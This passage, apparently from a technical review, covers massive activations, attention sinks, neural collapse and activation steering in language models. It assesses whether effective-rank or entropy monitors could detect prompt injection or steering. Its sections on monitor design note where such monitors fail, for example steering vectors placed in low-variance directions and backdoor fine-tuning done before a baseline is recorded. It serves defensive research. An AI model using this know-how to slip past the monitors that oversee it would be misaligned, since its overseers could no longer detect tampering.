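These huge values hardly depend on the prompt, but the models need them. When the researchers set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict text. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over 100 sequences, accuracy was 68.94%, so the model makes almost no use of their variation.

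*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why massive activations usually appear on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. The result lies close to a direction that one or two early layers amplify enormously, usually in their feed-forward part. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. The residual stream carries these activations through the middle layers until late layers cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

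Massive activations help produce attention sinks. Before attention, each layer rescales every activation to a standard length. If a few huge coordinates account for nearly all of a vector's length, rescaling shrinks the other coordinates almost to nothing, and the result is nearly the same in every prompt. During training, attention heads can learn to attend to this fixed target. A head copies a value vector from each token it attends to, and the first token's value vector is unusually small, so attending there adds little to the residual stream.

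*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) counted the attention heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on natural text and 91% on random tokens. The subject of the text made a negligible difference, and chat models had about as many such heads as their base models.

The sinks in the LLaMA and Mistral models disappeared when the input was a single token repeated throughout. Gu and colleagues prove that all positions then have identical activations, so all of them are massive and none stands out. The token representations all lie at a single point away from the origin, so their uncentred effective rank is exactly 1, the lowest possible value.

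### How one long vector lowers the entropy

*Layer by Layer* (2025) reported that matrix-based entropy falls in the middle layers of language models and rises again towards the output. Researchers call this dip a compression valley. The paper left the cause to future work, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip to massive activations.

Their argument extends the bound from the previous section, σ₁² ≥ M + αR, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total for all the others. The alignment term α is the average of cos²θ over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths, where θ is the angle between a token's vector and the first token's. With the norm ratio c = M/R, the top direction's share of the total is at least

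p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

and σ₁² is at least (c + α)/(1 − α) times the sum of all the other squared singular values. To limit the entropy as well, the proof considers the most favourable case for diversity, in which the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the algebraic rank:

entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and a hundred others have a length of 10, with no alignment to the first. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and c is 100. The top direction holds at least 100/101 of the total, or 99.0%. The three terms of the entropy bound are about 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046, which sum to 0.101, so the effective rank is at most e^0.101, or 1.11. The effective rank reaches this value when the hundred other vectors are perpendicular to each other, which is the greatest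 diversity they could have.

The same formula shows how little the effective rank of the whole cloud depends on the tokens that carry the content.

| First token's length | Other tokens, each of length 10 | Effective rank, all tokens | Effective rank without the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100, mutually perpendicular | 1.11 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100, all on one line perpendicular to the first | 1.06 | 1 |
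| 1,400 | 100, mutually perpendicular | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000, mutually perpendicular | 2.54 | 1,000 |

If an attack forced all hundred content tokens onto one line, the effective rank of the whole cloud would fall by only 0.05. Making the first token's vector 40% longer, with the others unchanged, would lower it by the same amount. Lengthening the prompt to a thousand content tokens would change it much more, raising it to 2.54.

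Alignment makes little difference when c is large. In the first example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases p only from 99.0% to 99.5%. If the first token's vector were the same length as the others, c would be 0.01 and p would be about 1% without alignment, so the bound would permit almost any level of diversity. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on diversity in layers without massive activations.

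### Measurements and ablations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, sinks and first-token length at every layer of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families. They ran the models on harmless text, the 7,500 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K training set. Entropy fell and sinks appeared where the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern was very similar on code, web prose and harder mathematics. The researchers also found it in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but they checked those on only one prompt.

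Layer-to-layer changes in first-token length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The correlation with sinks in the following layer was weaker, at 0.58. The test suits LLaMA3 8B poorly because its first token is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. A few abrupt jumps can also dominate such a correlation, so the comparison with the theorem is more informative. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy nearly equaled the theorem's upper bound, so the oversized first-token vector accounts for almost all of the compression there.

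To test causation, the researchers removed the output of LLaMA3 8B's first feed-forward layer at the first token only. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of sink heads dropped from at least 85% to zero. The unit of entropy is uncertain because the text gives the values in bits, while the graphs label them as normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits means an effective rank of about 1.4, whereas a normalised entropy of 0.5 would mean an effective rank of 10 for a 100-token prompt. In either case, the intervention removed most of the collapse, but it is unclear how diverse the remaining tokens were.

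Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed the activations from every stage. In some models, attention sinks persisted after the entropy recovered. Removing the activations probably also damaged the models' predictions, as zeroing them did in LLaMA2-7B. The intervention therefore shows where the low entropy comes from but not whether an undamaged model needs it.

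These layers can still hold content despite their low entropy. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations answered multiple-choice questions best between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, where compression is strongest. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the entropy valley but disputes that its lowest point has the best representations. In its tests, texts separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise.

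### A fixed layer of onset

The layer at which compression begins depends on the model rather than the input. In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the transition at layer 5 whatever the input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, likewise found a single onset layer in each model they examined. From that layer on in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured both ends of the valley.

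| Model | Total layers | Layers that create massive activations | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The strength of the sinks varies with the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 20,000 passages of educational web text through Pythia 410M and compared prompts that produced strong sinks with those that produced weak ones. The two groups differed in the middle and last layers but had almost the same amount of mixing in the early layers. If injected text draws attention away from the first token, a detector would have to distinguish that shift from this ordinary variation.

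### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that paying so much attention to a token with no meaning protects the model from rank collapse and related problems. Every active head mixes information between tokens, and a deep model that reads long texts risks mixing too much. Because the first token's value vector is small, a head that attends to it leaves the other activations almost unchanged. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token and has little effect.

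To test the idea, the researchers changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", for example, and measured how far the change spread to the activations of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. They also expected larger models to need more protection. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with very strong sinks rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

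The extra spreading in the Gemma test may partly reflect a general breakdown. In the same paper, Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token always in first place, and removing the token then raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Gemma may depend on its start token in the same way.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide better evidence about what sinks are for, because they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch under different designs. One design gave each head a gate that could scale down its output depending on the current activation. The measured sink rate fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while prediction quality stayed the same. This fits the view that heads need a way to switch off and use the first token for this when they have no gate. Another design, with extra normalisation, cut the largest activation to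 520 but left the sink rate at 44.7%, so sinks do not require massive activations.

Shi and colleagues argue that the first token's rigid direction makes attention less responsive to the input. They weakened that direction by masking some of the coordinates that enter the attention layers. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then gained about half a point on a test of general knowledge and just under a point on science questions. These small gains are compatible with Barbero and colleagues' account, since the change weakened the sinks without removing them.

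If that account is right, the usual interpretation of low diversity is wrong for the middle layers, because the effective rank of all the token representations together is lowest in the same layers where attention sinks keep the other tokens distinct.

### Consequences for a monitor

The collapse occurs on nearly all prompts, so a low effective rank for the whole cloud is very weak evidence of an attack. The first token's activation causes the collapse, and it cannot reveal an injection because later text cannot change it. In a chat model that always begins with the same start token, this activation is identical for every prompt. A monitor should therefore leave the first token out of the cloud or record it separately.

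Excluding the first position is enough for only some models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the top direction's share of the variance with and without that position. The share fell from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2, but only from 92.4% to 88.2% in Pythia-160M and from 95.7% to 91.6% in Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 is one of the models in which Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on the first token alone. Large activations on other tokens might explain the Pythia results, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found one head in Pythia 410M that seemed to use a different token as its sink. It is safer to identify tokens with oversized activations by the length of their activation vectors than by their position.

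The sink may also affect the representations of the remaining tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that when these tokens all attend to the sink, this adds a single strong direction to the attention layer's output. However, the derivation assumes that all tokens have value vectors of similar size. The first token's value vector is usually much smaller, so the real effect is probably weaker.

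High-variance directions may have little effect on the model's output, even on ordinary tokens. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the highest-variance directions appear to be coordinates with huge, nearly constant values, and removing the variation along them while keeping the average did not impair the function under study. A change in effective rank can therefore come entirely from directions that don't affect the answer.

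The monitor also needs a separate baseline for each layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the compressed phase at roughly 20% to 85% of a model's depth, after which the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long. Comparing an early layer with a middle one would therefore show a collapse in almost any prompt. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses the term "bottleneck depth" for the point where effective rank is lowest, and that point is a convenient landmark for such a baseline.

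Baselines do not transfer between models. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for all tokens and creates the disparity by shrinking all but the oversized ones, while a model with gated attention may have hardly any massive activations. A fair comparison sets a suspicious prompt against harmless prompts of similar length, at the same layer of the same model, with the oversized tokens removed from both.

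## Collapse produced by training

The compression described so far happens anew with each prompt. Training can also narrow a model's activations in a lasting way, before anyone tries to steer it. The best-studied case is in image classifiers, where the narrowing usually accompanies better performance.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

The last layer of an image classifier turns each image into an activation, and a linear rule then picks the class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven standard image collections, and continued after the networks had practically stopped making errors on the training images. The activations approached an arrangement they called neural collapse. The activations of all images in a class converge on their class mean. The class means become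 equally far from the average of all classes, and the angles between them, measured from that average, become equal and as wide as possible. The linear rule's vector for each class lines up with that class's mean, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

This is different from rank collapse, in which the representations of the tokens in one prompt become alike. It is also unrelated to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output.

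Suppose a network sorts equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, and its activations have 512 coordinates. After a full collapse, the activations take only three distinct values, one per class. Subtracting the overall mean gives three vectors a, b and c that sum to zero, so c = −(a + b), which lies in the same plane as a and b. The activations therefore span at most two of the 512 dimensions. The vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The variance is 0.5 along both axes, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are exactly 2. By the same argument, C classes leave at most C − 1 dimensions.

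A collapsed network with 1,000 classes and enough coordinates would have an effective rank of 999. This rank depends on how many answers the task allows and doesn't measure how many of them the network represented as possible for a given image.

Tight clusters that lie far apart make classification easier, because noise is less likely to push an image across a boundary between classes. Test accuracy rose in 18 of Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and image collection between the first practically error-free pass through the training data and the final pass. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, though one network lost 2.7 points on ImageNet. As the representations narrowed, fooling the networks also took larger changes to an image. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows several settings in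 which more collapse on the training images goes with worse performance on new images or new tasks.

### Why language models do not fully collapse

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modelling breaks all four of the usual conditions for neural collapse:

- The classes should not outnumber the coordinates by more than one. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and, in its 8-billion-parameter version, 4,096 coordinates.
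- Every class should have the same number of examples, whereas some tokens are far more common than others.
- Near-identical inputs should belong to the same class. In the stories that Wu and Papyan used, over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models see their data only a few times and never get there.

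The first of these also makes the C − 1 limit irrelevant, since 127,999 is far more than the number of directions available.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple synthetic stories. Larger and longer-trained models moved part of the way towards collapse. Activations that preceded the same token, which form a class, varied less relative to the distance between classes. The class means also spread more evenly, but the output vectors did not line up with them. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, the evenness of the class means explained about 49% of the variation in prediction error on new text, and the variation within classes explained 19%.

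The trend with model size that Wu and Papyan report may be partly an artefact. Their measure of variation within classes divides by the squared distance between class means twice, but dividing once would make it independent of scale. Doubling the length of every activation therefore cuts the measure to a quarter without any change of shape, and Wu and Papyan report that class means were longer in wider and longer-trained models. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, traces a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of that work to a similar measure.

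Abrahao instead splits the total variance into three shares, which do not depend on scale. The context share measures how far the activations from which a model has to predict the same token, such as "dog", spread around their mean. The token-identity share measures how far each token's mean is from the mean of a wider category of tokens, and the category share measures how far the category means are from the overall mean. A clustering algorithm formed the ten categories, which partly match parts of speech. The measurements come from the second-to-last layer.

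| Model | Context | Token identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Full neural collapse would reduce the context share to zero. In 13 of the 14 models, the share was between 79% and 91%, and it did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which varied a hundredfold. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the category means lie almost on one line.

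Abrahao argues that the remaining variance stores information that the model needs. For a category of two tokens, the paper proves that

spread within the category ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R limits the length of the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The idea behind the proof is that predictions can change with the context only if the logits change, and the logits can change only if the activations do. With q = 0.5, I = 0.5 (in natural-logarithm units) and R = 1, the spread is at least 2. If the context gave no information, the minimum would be zero and the category could collapse. The corresponding limit on logits held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested, but it is loose, with a median variance 21 times the minimum. For larger categories the limit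 is still a conjecture.

These results fit poorly with the deliberation premise. The total spread within a category had no consistent relation to how much the choice of token depended on context. The spread among the token means increased with this dependence and was largest where the context left little uncertainty about the next token. However, the results compare categories across many contexts, so they do not show what happens within a single decision.

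### Effective rank during pretraining

Diversity also rises and falls while a language model learns. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective rank of final-layer prompt clouds at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models and found three phases.

1. In the warm-up phase, effective rank falls quickly, and the models produce repetitive text that ignores the context.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, it grows two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data.
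3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it falls again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this phase.

Diversity fell once while the models were producing poor text and once while they were becoming more capable. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not show these phases. OLMo-2 7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression later in pretraining.

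Ordinary learning can cause compression by itself. A small linear model reproduced the sequence when some classes were more frequent than others and there were fewer coordinates than classes. Frequent classes separated first, and the cloud of representations expanded. Rare classes then had to share existing directions, and the strongest directions grew fastest. Removing either condition eliminated the final compression.

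Li, Agrawal and colleagues also tested which directions Pythia-1B needs to answer science questions. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, which have the greatest influence on effective rank, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%, so the model did not need them for this task.

In Pythia models, Abrahao's category share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to about 6%, and then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. In the artificial languages of *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), by contrast, category structure appears early, then disappears and does not return.

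### Effective rank after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In Tülu-3.1-8B, which went through all three in this order, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during RLVR.

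RLVR also made the model's solutions less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it improved the model's results with 16 attempts per problem but worsened them with 256. A simple example shows how this can happen. A model that solves each problem in 1% of its attempts will solve about 15% of the problems within 16 attempts and 92% within 256. If training makes it always solve half of the problems and never solve the other half, both figures become 50%. The results after RLVR are close to the combination of narrower geometry and fewer alternatives that the hypothesis describes, but a standard training method produced them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational, so the narrowing may not have caused the loss of variety.

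The direction of the effect is also uncertain for supervised fine-tuning. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four successive rounds lowered effective rank from 74% to 58% of the number of coordinates. The study pooled the tokens of many texts instead of using last tokens, and mostly trained small add-on matrices. Either difference might explain the opposite sign. But the evidence is weak, because the paper reads partly like a plan for a study and does not name the model behind these figures, and because 74% would be a remarkably even spread for a language model.

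### Memorisation and shrinking dimension

Memorisation is the nearest training-time parallel to the idea that low dimension means less thought, since a network that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, gave random labels to a fraction of the images in a training set, often half. No general rule connects such an image to its label, so a network can only memorise it. The researchers then measured the cloud of activations for each class. Their measure of dimension reflects the directions that matter for separating the classes with a flat boundary, so it is different from effective rank.

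Early in training, the networks had not learned the random labels and assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true classes. By the end they had memorised the labels, and in the late layers the cloud of representations for each random label had become smaller and lower in dimension. The early layers had hardly changed. Resetting only the last convolutional layer of one network to its state at an earlier stage restored more than 90% of the network's best test accuracy, which is good evidence that memorisation was concentrated in the late layers.

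The parallel with steering is weak, however, because the dimension also shrank in late layers for correctly labelled images, including when the network performed best on new images. Shrinking shows that a layer has grouped images under one label, whether the network learned a general rule or memorised the examples. In a related test with 10% random labels, the dimension for new images was higher in the medium-sized networks that performed worse. The dimension can also grow during memorisation, as it did when the language models learned short phrases. However, the image dimension was measured separately for each class, while the language-model dimension was measured across a varied collection of prompts.

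### The same model as its own baseline

A model may keep information even when post-training narrows its representations. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, distinguish information that training erases, information that remains but no longer affects decisions, and information that remains in use but accounts for less of the variance. They used artificial sequences, generated by a process with hidden states, to compare three Qwen models before and after post-training. To predict such a sequence well, a model has to track the probability of each hidden state. Post-training lowered effective rank in the later half of the network by 12% to 19%, but linear classifiers could recover these probabilities almost as well as before.

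Effective rank can fall without changing a model's output. Suppose two directions have equal variance, so the effective rank is 2. If training shrinks the activations along one of them tenfold and makes the next layer's weights for that direction ten times larger, the output stays the same but the effective rank falls to 1.06. Normalisation prevents an exact version of this in a real transformer, but something similar happened in small transformers that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained. After supervised fine-tuning, information that the task did not reward was still 98% as recoverable as before, but the models' decisions were only 15% as sensitive to it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model earned the same reward and kept the full sensitivity. Weakening the penalty to levels common in practice shrank the information's share of the variance much further,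 but decisions still used it.

A low effective rank may therefore reflect only how a developer trained the model. Suppose a base model scores 100 on harmless prompts and its post-trained version scores between 81 and 88, in line with the Qwen results. A monitor that raised an alarm at a 10% drop from the base model's score would flag normal operation all the time. Only a change relative to the same model's baseline could indicate steering at run time, and every update to the weights calls for a new baseline. The comparison would still miss any narrowing that backdoor fine-tuning caused before anyone recorded the baseline.

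## What a steering vector does to rank and entropy

Activation steering is the easiest test of the concentration premise, because the operator knows exactly what changes. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change their centred diversity at that layer (see the section on measurement), so any real narrowing must arise in later layers.

### At the injection layer

Let h be an activation in a set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which determines the variance along every direction. Steering replaces each h with h + s, where s is the steering vector multiplied by its strength. The mean moves to μ + s. Since (h + s) − (μ + s) = h − μ, every activation keeps its position relative to the mean. Σ therefore does not change, and neither does any measure computed from it.

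Uncentred measures use the second moment instead, which is the average of hhᵀ:

second moment before steering = Σ + μμᵀ

second moment after steering = Σ + (μ + s)(μ + s)ᵀ

The last term has only one direction, and its size grows with the square of the length of μ + s. A long steering vector therefore tends to give the uncentred cloud one dominant direction.

Suppose the activations have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the steering vector s has a length of 30. Adding s raises the second moment along s from 1 to 1 + 30² = 901 and leaves it at 1 in the other 99 directions. The second moments then sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 901² + 99 = 811,900. The uncentred participation ratio therefore falls from 100 to 1,000² / 811,900, or about 1.23, while the centred ratio stays at 100.

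A typical activation in this cloud has length 10, so a steering vector of length 30 is very strong. Weaker vectors also have a large effect on the uncentred measures. The last column of the table shows in advance what the next layer does.

| Length of steering vector | Centred participation ratio | Uncentred participation ratio | Uncentred effective rank | Variance in the other directions after normalisation |
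|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 20.2 | 63.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 0.1 |

Steering can also raise uncentred measures. If the clean cloud had a mean of length 30, its uncentred participation ratio would be about 1.23, and a steering vector that cancelled the mean would raise the ratio to 100.

The centred result holds only if every activation in the cloud gets the same push. If the operator steers half of the activations with the vector of length 30, the cloud splits into two groups, the centred variance along s rises to 226, and the centred participation ratio falls to about 2.1. This could happen in a token cloud if the operator steers only the generated tokens. Some methods also adjust the length of the push for each activation. If that length has a standard deviation of 5, the variance along s rises to 26 and the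 centred participation ratio falls to 20.2. In both cases the ratio falls because the steering is uneven, while the spread in the other 99 directions stays the same.

Operators sometimes remove a direction instead of adding a vector. If u is a vector of length 1, the operator replaces h with h − (u·h)u, which sets the variance along u to zero. This can lower the algebraic rank and the participation ratio by at most one each. Let T be the sum of the variances that remain, R the sum of their squares and v the variance removed. The participation ratio is T²/R after the removal. Before the removal it was at most (T + v)² / (R + v²), which never exceeds T²/R + 1. In the example it falls from 100 to 99. The ratio can also rise a lot if the removed direction held most of the variance. For a cloud with a variance of 901 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others, removing the first direction raises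 the ratio from 1.23 to 99.

### After the next layer

The next layer rescales the activations to a standard length before using them. In the example, steering increases the typical length from 10 to √1,000, or about 31.6. Rescaling to a length of 10 divides every coordinate by about 3.16, so the variance in the 99 other directions shrinks tenfold. The layer therefore receives activations that vary less between prompts.

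This shrinkage alone hardly changes the number of directions in use, because all 99 shrink by about the same factor and the centred participation ratio stays at about 99. The ratio can fall when the shrunken variation mixes with variation that has kept its full size. For example, if the operator steers only the last token, attention still brings in unsteered information from earlier tokens. Suppose the attention part passes on the last token's normalised activation and adds a variance of 1 along five directions from earlier tokens. The participation ratio of its output would be about 96 without steering and about 32 with it. In this way, a simple shift could cause a real loss of diversity, but only in what the layer adds, because the residual stream still carries the activation at its original size.

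Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, measured the geometry of a real model's activations one layer after the injection. They froze Qwen3-4B and trained steering vectors to make it imitate a version of itself trained with RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They then ran the steered and unsteered models on the same inputs, centred each set of activations on its own mean, and compared the 20 directions with the most variance in each set.

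When the injection was in a lower or middle layer, the two sets of directions nearly coincided and accounted for almost the same total variance, and the mean moved little relative to its length. When the injection was near the output, the directions matched less well and the mean moved further, but the variance in the top 20 directions still changed little.

The steering vectors also worked best in the lower and middle layers, where the geometry changed least. Across five models, one vector per steered layer recovered over 85% of the improvement from RLVR on most tasks. Steering can therefore be effective without visibly concentrating the activations. The measurements could still have missed some concentration, because the total variance of the top 20 directions does not show how evenly it is spread among them, or what happens in the other 2,540 directions. These vectors also improved the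 model's reasoning, whereas an attacker's vector might be more disruptive.

Cai and colleagues also found that only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length lay within the tenth of directions with the most variance in ordinary activations, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Effective rank and the participation ratio depend mostly on high-variance directions, so they are poorly suited to detecting such vectors. The behaviour did not depend on one particular direction either. The researchers trained eight sets of vectors in turn for a science test, each perpendicular to the earlier ones at every steered layer. The first set gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 67.5%, and the eighth still gave 62.0%.

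Predictive entropy depends on where the steering vector points relative to the vocabulary. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector s to the final activation h changes the logits from Wh to Wh + Ws, where W is the unembedding matrix. Because s is the same for every prompt, the centred rank of the activations does not change, but the predictions concentrate on a few tokens if Ws strongly favours them. Cai and colleagues decoded their vectors through the unembedding matrix and measured entropy on a scale where 1 means that all tokens are equally likely. Vectors from lower and middle layers had an entropy close to that of random directions, which was 0.95. From about layer 26, the entropy was lower, and the favoured tokens increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". These words introduce second thoughts, so low predictive entropy does not necessarily mean a loss of deliberation.

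### Activations that no prompt produces

Steered activations can keep their diversity and still lie outside the range that the model normally produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space. A steered activation matches a natural one only if the squared distance between them is zero. If the model uses smooth activation functions, this squared distance is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero with probability zero. The proof covers vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

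The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it has limited bearing on diversity or damage. By the same reasoning, even a random vector a billionth of a unit long would produce activations that match no prompt, but the model would behave as before. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations come to natural ones.

Their experiments give some idea of the distance. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that reproduced the activation. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token with steered ones. The tokens whose activations came closest mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced ordinary behaviour without steering. They also gave a Llama model up to 64 examples of answers to harmful requests. With more examples, the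 model's activations moved further from the steered ones, even though the larger sets began to overcome its refusals.

Steering vectors and examples in a prompt can therefore affect behaviour similarly through different activations, even if the Bayesian equation of Bigelow and colleagues describes both. A geometric effect found with steering vectors might not appear under prompt injection or a jailbreak.

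Steering in a straight line can also move a model's activations into the space between those it naturally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one day to another. Probability jumped between non-adjacent days when the path was a straight line across the loop, but moved through the days in order when the path followed the loop.

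The researchers ran the same test with months, letters and ages. Near the midpoint of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single valid answer. That looks more like confusion than a model settling on one option. In all four tasks, distances along the curve matched differences in the model's predictions better than straight-line distances did. In the age task, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

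*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses a similar idea to explain why strong steering damages a model. It compares two valid, matching answers to a question, one that expresses the target trait and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the log odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log odds that the model gives either of them rather than something else. For example, suppose strong steering changes the answers' probabilities from 8% and 2% to 0.9% and 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but utility falls from −2.2 to −4.6 because the combined probability of the two answers drops from 10% to 1%.

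As the strength m grows, preference first changes in a straight line and then levels off, while utility is highest near zero strength and declines on both sides. Xu and colleagues fit both with a decay factor D:

preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

The other letters are fitted constants, and m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

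Xu and colleagues interpret D as a loss of validity when steering takes activations away from a low-dimensional region where natural ones concentrate. They assume that this region exists and do not measure the distance to it. Length normalisation can produce a curve of the same form without any such region. In the 100-dimensional example, a steering vector of length m makes the next layer multiply the original content of each activation by about

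1 / √(1 + m²/100)

This is D(m) with m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = ½, so a good fit does not show which explanation is right. Neither explanation requires the activations to occupy fewer directions.

### Narrower text and lost capability

Strong steering often makes a model's answers more alike. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. They used four ways of computing the vector and ten strengths, and in each setting generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts. They measured variety across answers by how well the whole set compressed, since repetitive text compresses better.

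Variety across answers fell as steering strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where variety rose (a correlation of 0.73). Variety of words within single answers usually fell too, but the correlations for unfaithfulness and toxicity were close to zero. These correlations measure how consistently variety changed with strength, not how much variety the models lost. Steering also tended to shorten the smaller model's answers and lengthen the larger one's, which affects compression. Deshpande and colleagues cut answers to the median length to reduce this effect, but acknowledge that some bias remains.

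Less varied text is weak evidence of less varied activations. A steering vector can favour the same words on every prompt, so answers may become more alike even though the activations at the injection layer keep their full spread around the mean. The repetitive text can then make later activations less varied. A researcher can avoid this effect by measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, or by running identical text through the steered and unsteered models.

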